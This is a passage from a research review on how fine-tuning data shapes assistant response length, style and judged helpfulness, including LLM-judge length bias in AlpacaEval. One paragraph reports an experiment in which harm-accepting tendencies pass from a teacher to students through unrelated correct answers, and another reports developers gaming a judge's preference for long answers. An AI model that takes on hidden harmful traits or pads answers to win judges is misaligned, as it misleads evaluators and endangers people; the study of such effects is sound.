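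The models wrote in a more consistent style than people did. On the LIMA prompts, the standard deviation of layout features per sentence was 1.37 for people and between 0.39 and 0.58 for the models. The standard deviation of perplexity, measured with Llama 3 8B, was 1.53 for people and between 0.38 and 0.64 for the models. The human answers varied more on these measures even though LIMA's compilers had tried to make their dataset uniform.

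This comparison is between many human authors and one model at a time, so it doesn't show that a model is more consistent than a single person. That distinction matters little to dataset builders, since human-written datasets usually have many authors. Using several teacher models should restore some of the variation.

### Accuracy, usefulness and completeness

An accurate response contains no false statements, a useful one helps with the request, and a complete one covers everything the user needs. "Put it in the fridge" is accurate and useful advice about leftover rice, but it is incomplete if the user also needs to know how soon. A single quality score can hide which of these qualities a response lacks.

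The helpfulness and correctness scores in Li and colleagues' comparison sometimes diverge. GPT-4 rated 100 responses from each source, with higher scores being better.

| Writer | Coding: helpfulness | Coding: correctness | LIMA: helpfulness | LIMA: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.29 | 3.70 | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.91 | 4.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.18 | 2.71 | 3.85 | 4.22 |
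| Llama 2 13B | 1.85 | 1.70 | 3.29 | 3.48 |

GPT-4 rated Llama 2 70B's answers to the coding questions almost as helpful as the human answers but much less correct. On the LIMA prompts, Llama 2 70B's answers scored slightly higher for correctness than the human ones. GPT-3.5, the commercial teacher, had a clear advantage over Llama 2 70B only in coding. Correctness thus depended on both the teacher and the subject. These scores are for old models, and GPT-4 may have missed errors. Schaffelder and Gatt's statistics on newer teachers don't cover correctness, so they can't show whether the commercial advantage in coding has lasted.

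### What error audits found

Self-Instruct, whose data came from a version of GPT-3 not trained on human feedback, had the worst results of the early audits. Wang and colleagues checked 200 examples and judged that 79% of the inputs suited their instructions and only 58% of the responses were acceptable. Only 54% of the examples passed on instruction, input and response together. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, and one of the researchers did all the labelling.

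For *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 professional language experts examine 6,000 examples from Alpaca. The experts first set aside 1,088, mostly because the input was unusable or the subject was too specialised. They found deficiencies in 46.8% of the rest and revised 2,301 examples. The researchers then classified the response revisions by their main purpose:

- 43.7% added missing angles, explanation or reasoning.
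- 24.5% improved fluency, relevance or logic.
- 23.3% changed the layout or tone.
- 6.7% corrected facts, calculations or violations of common sense.
- 1.9% dealt with safety or other matters.

Most of the faults were therefore incompleteness or poor presentation. The corrections in the fourth group amount to about 3% of the examples the experts fully examined. That figure probably underestimates factual errors, because each revision counts only under its main purpose and the experts had already set aside the specialised questions, where errors are harder to spot.

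The scoring rules also made short answers more likely to need revision. A response with a flaw in correctness, relevance or completeness could score at most 80 out of 100, and the last 20 points rewarded richness and a warm tone. The experts had to revise each deficient example until it scored at least 95. A short, correct answer could therefore count as deficient, so the 46.8% is not an error rate.

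Wu and colleagues audited a larger dataset, LaMini, which has 2.58 million responses from ChatGPT. Eight people graded 400 examples from each of its parts on a scale from A to D. The grades were high overall, but wrong answers were more common among instructions generated from Wikipedia topics and those taken from or modelled on older task collections. The grading guide's sample A-grade response, about remote working, includes the claim that people are "constantly recharging into each other's networks", so the graders' standards may have been generous.

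Human-built datasets have errors too. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) checked P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, two collections that people had assembled from existing language tasks. In P3, they inspected the 20 tasks whose responses a model predicted least well. They found empty responses, serious spelling and factual errors, and prompts that had lost essential information when software shortened them. In Super-NaturalInstructions, they compared 1,613 tasks before and after a final round of peer review. Reviewers had changed responses in 455 tasks, and in 17 of these, annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error.

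The same researchers studied examples from Alpaca that volunteers had corrected or removed. Some of the faults, such as empty responses, resemble those in the human collections. Others are more typical of a model that generates its own tasks. In one of their examples, the task is to identify the species of a bird, the input is "<Image of a bird>", and the answer is "Western Great Egret". There was no picture, so the model made up the answer as well as the question.

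These audits can't establish whether people or models make more errors, because they used different standards and chose examples differently. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, for instance, deliberately looked where errors were likely. The audits do show that human-written data can contain errors, and that many faults in human-built collections come from converting old data rather than from the original writers.

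### Model-written text in "human" data

Some contributors to human datasets use language models to write their responses. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones written before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals for these two estimates together run from 20% to 61%.

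The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found a similar rate on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that models had written about a third of 168 summaries. They then tested deterrents on 720 more workers. The estimated share was 27.6% with no deterrent and 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy.

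Removing model-written text can discard some of the better responses. Summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but they also resembled one another more. A direct request not to use models reduced the number of key terms even in summaries classed as human.

The share of AI-assisted work is much lower across online research as a whole. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Yet 68.4% of the workers had used it for a study at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

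The difference between a share of workers and a share of submissions also helps explain other high figures. When Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from an online platform, 34% said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. That figure doesn't measure how many of their answers a model had written.

Sehgal and colleagues' estimate could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The summarising experiments are probably a closer guide to instruction data than the 1% average, which includes many studies with only ratings or multiple-choice questions. Writing a full response takes effort, and a worker can easily paste the request into a chatbot. But Dolly and OpenAssistant relied on employees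 and volunteers, so rates among paid crowd workers may not apply to those datasets.

Dataset builders often can't tell which crowdsourced answers were written by models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written answers, most often because of the writing style or an unusually fast reply. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. More than half had excluded the suspect answers, but six had kept some without marking them.

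Collecting answers from the web doesn't avoid the problem. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports that 10% of 10,000 English-language webpages sampled in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. The sample mixes old and new pages, and the share has been rising since late 2022. Anyone repeating LIMA's method today would need to check the answers' posting dates as well as their quality.

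Model-written responses in data labeled as human-written make human and model data look more alike than they are. Suppose human responses average 80 tokens and model responses average 240. If a third of the responses labeled as human came from the model, the average for the human-labeled data would rise to 133 tokens, and the measured gap would shrink from 160 tokens to 107.

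## How fine-tuning passes length and style to the assistant

The end marker is a training target like any other token, so a student model learns the typical length of its training responses along with their wording and layout, even if its developers never specify a length.

### How a model learns when to stop

At every position in a response, the model gives some probability to the end marker. SFT lowers that probability wherever the training response continues and raises it where the response ends. A response of 80 tokens, counting the marker, contains 79 examples of continuing and one of stopping.

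Suppose a very simple model gives the marker the same probability $q$ at every position, whatever the prompt. It trains on two responses of 80 and 240 tokens, which are close to the averages for the Databricks employees and the twelve models in Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison. Leaving aside the choice of words, the loss summed over both responses is

$$-318 \log(1-q) - 2 \log q$$

This loss is lowest when $q$ equals the share of positions at which a response stops, $2/320 = 1/160$. The model's outputs then average $1/q = 160$ tokens, the same as the training responses. Averaging the loss over all 320 tokens gives the same result, because dividing by a constant doesn't move the minimum.

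Some developers instead average the loss within each response first, and then across responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version, which divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Both responses then have equal weight, and the best $q$ is the average of their separate stopping rates:

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{80} + \frac{1}{240}\right) = \frac{1}{120}$$

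The average output is now 120 tokens, a quarter shorter, although the data are the same.

How developers average the training loss affects which style the assistant learns. If one of two responses is three times as long as the other, it has 75% of the weight when developers average over all tokens, but 50% when they average within each response first. In a dataset with equal numbers of short human responses and long model responses, averaging over all tokens can therefore let the model's wording and layout dominate the training.

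A missing end marker can also make outputs much longer. If software cuts off the longer response just before its marker, the simple model's training data has 319 positions and only one stop. The stopping probability that best fits the data falls to 1/319, and the model's average output length roughly doubles.

A real model's stopping rate depends on the prompt and the text so far. If factual questions have short training responses and requests for a guide have long ones, a model can learn a stopping rate of 1/80 for the questions and 1/240 for the guides. Both ways of averaging then give the same answer. The averaging method matters most when similar prompts have training responses of very different lengths.

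### Why training copies wording and layout

A good response can usually begin in several ways, but SFT treats the training response's wording as the only correct one. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe this as a target that gives probability 1 to the token in the training response and 0 to every other token. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. For token $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is

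$$p_k - Q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for the token and $Q_k$ is the target.

Suppose a model gives "To" a probability of 0.60 and "First" a probability of 0.02, and the training response starts with "First". SFT raises the score for "First" with a strength of 0.98 and lowers the score for "To" with a strength of 0.60, although either word would have been fine. The upward push is strongest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and many of these are matters of style. Xie and colleagues show three maths solutions and mark the tokens to which both the student and a stronger model gave a low probability. These tokens make up between 4% and 17% of each solution and tend to be stylistic or linking words such as "First" and "Therefore".

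To test whether a softer target would help, the researchers compared standard SFT with three alternatives:

- Probability weighting multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives it. In the example above, the push towards "First" falls from 0.98 to about 0.02.
- Distillation mixes the usual target with a teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens.
- Target-SFT, the researchers' own method, relies more on a teacher's probabilities wherever the student finds the training token unlikely.

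One study used four methods to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on 15,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) led to the longest responses, which closely matched the training data in length and tone. But the model gained little of the benefit of long reasoning, averaging only 19.7% on five maths tests, against 25.3% with distillation, 39.0% with probability weighting and 41.2% with Target-SFT.

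The researchers based the finding about tone on reading the outputs, not on a measurement. Distillation and Target-SFT also used an instruction-tuned teacher, which may have influenced response length. Weaker imitation isn't always better, since the 7-billion-parameter version of the model scored 40.6% with standard SFT and 32.2% with probability weighting on the same data. On the study's other two datasets, the trained models that wrote longer responses were generally more accurate.

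### Which tokens change under LoRA and full tuning

The number of parameters that training changes also affects how deeply a student adopts the style of its data. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 2 models.

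Each tuned model wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, the base model then received the instruction and the response so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. The tuned model's token was classed as unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA mostly produced the same tokens as the base model would have. The differences were largely in the first 5% of each sentence, and the tokens that differed were mainly sentence openers such as "However" and style words such as "typically". Training on more examples hardly increased the differences. After full fine-tuning, the differences were larger, continued through the whole sentence and affected all kinds of words.

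About 81% of the words that began with a shifted token after full fine-tuning also appeared in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as the model borrowing from the data. The figure is weak evidence by itself, since 52,000 training examples will contain most of the common words anyway.

The contrast between the two methods may also be partly due to the learning rate (the size of each training step). The researchers used the same rate for both, whereas Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Some of the LoRA models' closeness to the base model could come from too little training. Even with the higher rate, Shi and colleagues found that LoRA changed newer models less than full fine-tuning did. Assistants trained on new facts with LoRA lost about half as many points on general tests as those trained with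 full fine-tuning, but they also learned only about a third as much.

### How training length relates to output length

Ghosh and colleagues also measured output length after full fine-tuning on different datasets. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the student and the same test prompts every time.

| Training data | Mean length of training responses | Mean length of outputs |
|---|---|---|
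| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| LIMA, shortened by GPT-4 | 523 | 542 |
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |

The study labels these figures as tokens, but they are probably characters. The Alpaca and Dolly values are about four times Wang and colleagues' token counts, and LIMA's compilers discarded Stack Exchange answers longer than 4,096 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens.

Longer training responses led to longer outputs in every case, but the output lengths differed by a factor of less than three, while the training lengths differed by a factor of nine. The models fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly produced outputs longer than their training responses, while the model fine-tuned on LIMA produced outputs less than half as long as its training responses.

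Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and these differ in their prompts as well as their length. The two LIMA rows make a better comparison because GPT-4 shortened the responses and left the prompts unchanged. The training responses became 79% shorter, and the student's outputs became 53% shorter. GPT-4's rewriting will have changed the wording too, but such a large drop in output length is hard to explain unless the student learns response length itself from the training data. Copying length also reduced accuracy, since the student trained on the original LIMA sometimes made up facts to fill out its answers.

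The layout of the students' answers also followed their training data. When the researchers asked them how to relieve stress from work, the Alpaca student wrote one short paragraph. The LIMA student wrote what looked like a how-to page, with headings, numbered steps and the phrase "In this article". The Dolly student gave a bare list of ten suggestions, such as going to the gym or shopping. All three began as the same base model, so the differences came from the fine-tuning data.

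### What happens after training on short answers

Fine-tuning can also make an assistant's responses much shorter. Shi and colleagues trained three finished assistants of about 4 billion parameters each (SmolLM3, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on new facts from recent biomedical articles or technical documents. Each training set had 9,600 question-answer pairs, which the assistants went through only once. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the assistants' own answers to general instructions had averaged about 340.

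The table shows the results of full fine-tuning on four general tests, averaged over the three assistants and two subjects.

| Test | Median words before | Median words after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 190 | 20 | −44.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 242 | 42 | −28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 122 | 54 | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 46 | 23 | −30.5 |

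On IFEval, the median response shrank to 11% of its original length. One prompt asks for an all-lowercase letter encouraging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote 155 words. After training, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which isn't a letter and starts with a capital.

The assistants retained their knowledge, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling by only 0.4 points. The researchers scored that test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it didn't have to write anything. The other tests require a written answer, and on many of them the assistants had stopped showing their working or using the requested format. The share of BIG-Bench Hard answers from which the scoring software couldn't extract a result rose from 6% to 45%.

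Across 60 fine-tuned models, those with the largest drops in length also tended to have the largest drops in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard, 0.81 for MATH-500 and 0.77 for IFEval, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Short responses don't fully explain the drops in accuracy. Responses much longer than the original model's also failed more often, and on IFEval, accuracy fell by 11 points for instructions about length but by at least 55 points for those about structure or specific content. Length seems to be a sign of how far a model has moved from its earlier behaviour, as well as a problem in itself when a task needs several steps.

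The researchers then tried to prevent the change by adding replay, a second kind of training material intended to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour. The table shows how well different kinds of replay preserved response length and accuracy on IFEval.

| Replay material | Median length relative to original | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | −44.9 |
| The short factual answers themselves | 0.19 | −43.3 |
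| Text the assistant wrote without a prompt | 0.62 | −14.2 |
| An existing dataset's answers to general instructions | 0.74 | −7.4 |
| The assistant's own answers to general instructions | 0.85 | −2.6 |

An assistant trained with its own earlier answers as replay learned about as many new facts as it did without replay, and its answers kept most of their usual length. Replaying the existing dataset's answers worked less well, partly because other writers had written them in a different style. The last two rows also differ in the training loss, but when the researchers used the same loss for both, the assistant's own answers still did better, with a relative length of 0.82 and a fall of 4.0 points.

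The existing dataset also passed on a formatting quirk. About half of its answers to academic questions opened with an empty block meant for reasoning. After training on the dataset, SmolLM3 gave a probability of about 0.3 to opening its response to an MMLU question with the marker for such a block, up from almost zero. The markers for bold type and for the end of a response, both common in the dataset, also gained probability. SmolLM3's MMLU accuracy fell by 18 and 12 points in the two subjects, although these shifts in probability alone don't account for the fall.

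These experiments used small models and brief training, so larger assistants may change less. But the experiments show that one pass of training on short answers can undo a model's learned tendency to write longer ones, even when the short answers cover a narrow subject.

### Grammatical patterns that students keep

Students also pick up sentence structures that few readers would notice. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, used these structures to identify which teacher supplied a model's training data. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The short answer is" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They counted sequences of three to five parts of speech and compared the student's counts with those of each possible teacher. The comparison uses the relative frequency of each sequence, so a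 difference in response length alone has little effect.

The researchers trained two groups of 19 small student models, one on maths and one on conversation, with responses from known teacher models. Their method identified the right teacher for 18 of the maths students and 15 of the conversation students. When they removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, the method correctly identified none of the others as the teacher.

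They also examined twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained these models further, ten of them without any more R1 responses. The method still picked R1 from ten candidates in every case, both on maths problems and on conversational prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly. The inherited patterns had therefore survived later preference training and reinforcement learning.

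However, Jang and colleagues found that further SFT could make these patterns fade until the original teacher was impossible to identify. Closely related teachers were also hard to tell apart, so the method is better at recognising a family of models than a particular version.

Some inherited traits are even harder to see in the training text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one that tended to accept a risk of harming people to meet a business goal and one that tended to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only correct responses. Students trained on these responses took on some of their teacher's tendency, although the questions had nothing to do with safety. In tests with risky business decisions, two of the students avoided harm 28 and 23 percentage points more often when they had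 learned from the cautious teacher than from the risk-accepting one.

The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions, and many of those tokens were ordinary words or formatting. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the loss, the gaps shrank to 20 and 10 points. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen positions made little difference. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model. Even so, a dataset builder can't rule out inherited traits by reading the responses and checking that they are correct.

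### What else determines the length

The training data are only one influence on how much an assistant writes. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's predictions, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it changed those predictions less in larger models. A base model can also be long-winded for reasons unrelated to any dataset. Xie and colleagues noticed that their untuned models sometimes rambled, repeated themselves or failed to stop. Fine-tuning made their outputs more consistent.

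The prompt also affects response length, even after fine-tuning. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the same training cut the median response to about a tenth of its original length on IFEval but only to half on the programming test, presumably because a working program needs a certain amount of code. Poddar and colleagues found that directly asking for a minimal answer can have a similarly large effect.

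Preference training can change response length again after SFT, depending on whether the people or reward models comparing responses favour longer or shorter ones. Ghosh and colleagues measured outputs from models with no preference training, so their figures describe what is an intermediate stage of training for most commercial assistants. To know how much their SFT data contributed to response length, developers need to measure it before and after each stage of training.

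## What longer and more detailed data do to judged helpfulness

Models trained on longer, more detailed responses usually score higher when a language model judges their helpfulness. Researchers disagree about whether the higher scores reflect better answers or just longer ones, and several have designed tests to tell the two apart.

### Win rates by training dataset

AlpacaEval is a widely used test of this kind. Its 805 instructions come from five earlier test sets, including those of Self-Instruct (252 instructions) and OpenAssistant (188). For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer, presented in random order, and picks the better one. It has no answer key, so it can detect mistakes only from what it learned in training. In the first version, text-davinci-003 generated the reference answers.

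Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on each of their twelve datasets and ran AlpacaEval on the resulting models. The table orders the models by the length of their training responses. The last column gives each model's average score on five other tests, covering general knowledge, school maths, reasoning, multilingual question answering and programming.

| Training data | Mean response length (tokens) | Win rate (%) | Average on five other tests (%) |
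|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | 23.6 | 8.4 | 30.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 29.3 | 5.0 | 25.2 |
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 35.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38.7 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| Baize | 52.8 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| CoT (tasks with written-out reasoning) | 53.2 | 6.0 | 39.5 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 21.9 | 30.4 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming tasks) | 67.8 | 15.8 | 32.9 |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 13.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 63.1 | 32.5 |
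| OpenAssistant | 212.5 | 58.1 | 32.6 |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 70.5 | 36.3 |

Datasets with longer responses mostly produced student models with higher win rates. The rank correlation between response length and win rate is about 0.81. Wang and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their results.

The correlation doesn't prove that length caused the wins, because the datasets also differ in their writers and instructions. GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions as Alpaca but has longer responses, and the model trained on it won almost three times as often as the one trained on Alpaca. But GPT-4, which wrote those responses, is also more capable than text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's. GPT-4 was also the judge, and may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

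The type of task matters too. Flan V2, Super-NaturalInstructions and CoT consist mainly of academic tasks, while many of AlpacaEval's instructions are open-ended requests. Models trained on those datasets may have lost because they gave the wrong kind of answer. CoT and Baize have responses of almost the same length, yet the model trained on Baize won 21.9% of its comparisons and the one trained on CoT won only 6.0%. Dolly's responses are 41% longer than Alpaca's, but the model trained on Dolly won less often.

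A student's win rate correlated even more strongly, at 0.96, with the average number of different tokens in its own answers. That count reflects variety as well as length, because repeating a sentence doesn't raise it. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, but they warn that its preferences can hide differences in ability.

The table's last column supports that warning. The student trained on CoT had the best average on the other tests but one of the lowest win rates. The student trained on GPT4-Alpaca had the second-highest win rate, but its average of 32.5% was below the 33.6% that LLaMA scored without any tuning. The shortfall came from the multilingual test, and on the other four tests this student scored an average of 3.5 points higher than untuned LLaMA.

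Human raters also disagreed with GPT-4 in one comparison. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human and model-written data a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human data alone (43.4%). Eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 instructions, accepting only those that met the request without significant errors or repetition, and they accepted more of the larger model's answers.

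### Adjusting the win rate for length

A later version of AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the writer of the reference answers. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own answers by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that its score rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise but complete. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate considerably by changing only the prompt.

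The researchers' solution was to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They model the judge's verdict with a logistic regression:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the reference model, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. The formula adds up three influences on the verdict:

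- The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, represents how good the tested model is overall compared with the reference model.
- The length term depends on the difference in length divided by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.
- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the reference model than others. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ sets how much it matters for this pair of models.

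The calculation then has four steps.

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on the answers of more than 120 models.
2. Fit one regression to all the models together to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.
4. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and take the average.

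The result is the length-controlled win rate:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 for one instruction, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%, compared with 40% without the length term.

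With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was prompted for concise or detailed answers. The adjustment also changed some rankings considerably. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest losses were among open models with preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

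Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, where people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than the voters did, though it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favour long answers to some extent, so close agreement with them doesn't show that the adjusted score is free of length bias.

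Developers can still exploit the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were clearly better than the reference and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then penalised large values of the length coefficient, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

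A more basic limitation is the assumption that answers should be compared at equal length. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary safety warning, the regression can count part of the warning's value as an effect of length and remove that part.

### Comparing answers in the same length range

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges respond to the information in a long answer, not to its length. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer, and it depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the content is unpredictable given the instruction), and it usually grows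 with length. They assume that quality increases with the sum of the two.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in different ways and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Answers made three times as long by repeating the same text had a win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost most of their comparisons. Extra length therefore doesn't always raise an answer's win rate when GPT-4 is the judge.

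The two parts are less separate than the definition implies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a very long answer can become less consistent, which lowers its desirability. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is true or useful.

They then had GPT-4 write a set of answers in each of five length ranges and compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

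| Requested length (words) | Actual mean length (words) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Up to about 700 words, longer answers won more often, but controlling for length removed most of the increase. The longest answers did worse both with and without the control. The large drop in their length-controlled score may be partly an artifact of the method. Few of these answers can have been as short as the reference, so there was little data for the regression to estimate how they would score at equal length.

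Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, avoids the need for such an estimate by choosing a reference answer of similar length to the tested one. For example, a 450-word answer is compared with GPT-4's answer of 400 to 600 words. They used it to study Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. DPO made the models' answers roughly 40% longer and raised their ordinary win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Most of the improvement remained with references of similar length, where the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points.

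AdapAlpaca also has weaknesses. Answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words, and GPT-4's reference answers may vary in quality with length. If a question needs only 50 words, a 900-word answer is compared with a reference that is also padded, so it can win without any penalty for its length.

### Whether people share the preference

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge GPT-4's answers, with five people for each part of the test. The table compares their verdicts with GPT-4's. Every column shows win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers except the last, which shows the human verdicts when the reference answer came from the same length range.

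| Instruction to GPT-4 | People (%) | GPT-4 as judge (%) | Length-controlled (%) | People, similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

People disliked concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, and they liked detailed ones nearly as much. Hu and colleagues consider the length-controlled win rate unreliable because it differs from the human verdict by as much as 24 points. That comparison is unfair, because the length-controlled figure estimates the outcome at equal length, while the human verdicts in the second column are based on answers of different lengths. The last column is a better comparison, and the length-controlled figures are within 10 points of it.

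In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health questions with 11 participants, people tended to scan long answers for the parts they needed instead of reading everything. They still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. This suggests that people can appreciate detail they don't fully read, and they would be less likely to notice errors in it.

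Some LLM judges still favour length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared each judge's preference for the longer response with that of human annotators. GPT-4o mini's preference was 11.3 points higher than the annotators' and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points higher, while Qwen2.5-7B's and Phi-4-mini's were about 2 points lower. When the annotators called a tie and a judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Since the annotators judged these responses equal overall, the extra length probably had little value to them.

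Even small differences in length can correlate with a judge's preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared four models' summaries of 200 news or other articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This result is harder to interpret because one extra sentence may well contain an important point.

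### Separating padding from completeness

A judge that prefers longer answers could be responding to padding or to useful content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers designed to separate these explanations.

In 50 of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer with elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs a tie. The padding score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

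Another 25 pairs each contained a full answer and a version that software had cut to about 40% of its length, reducing the average from 485 words to 182. The longer answer in these pairs really is more complete, and the completeness score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose it.

| Judge | Padding score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
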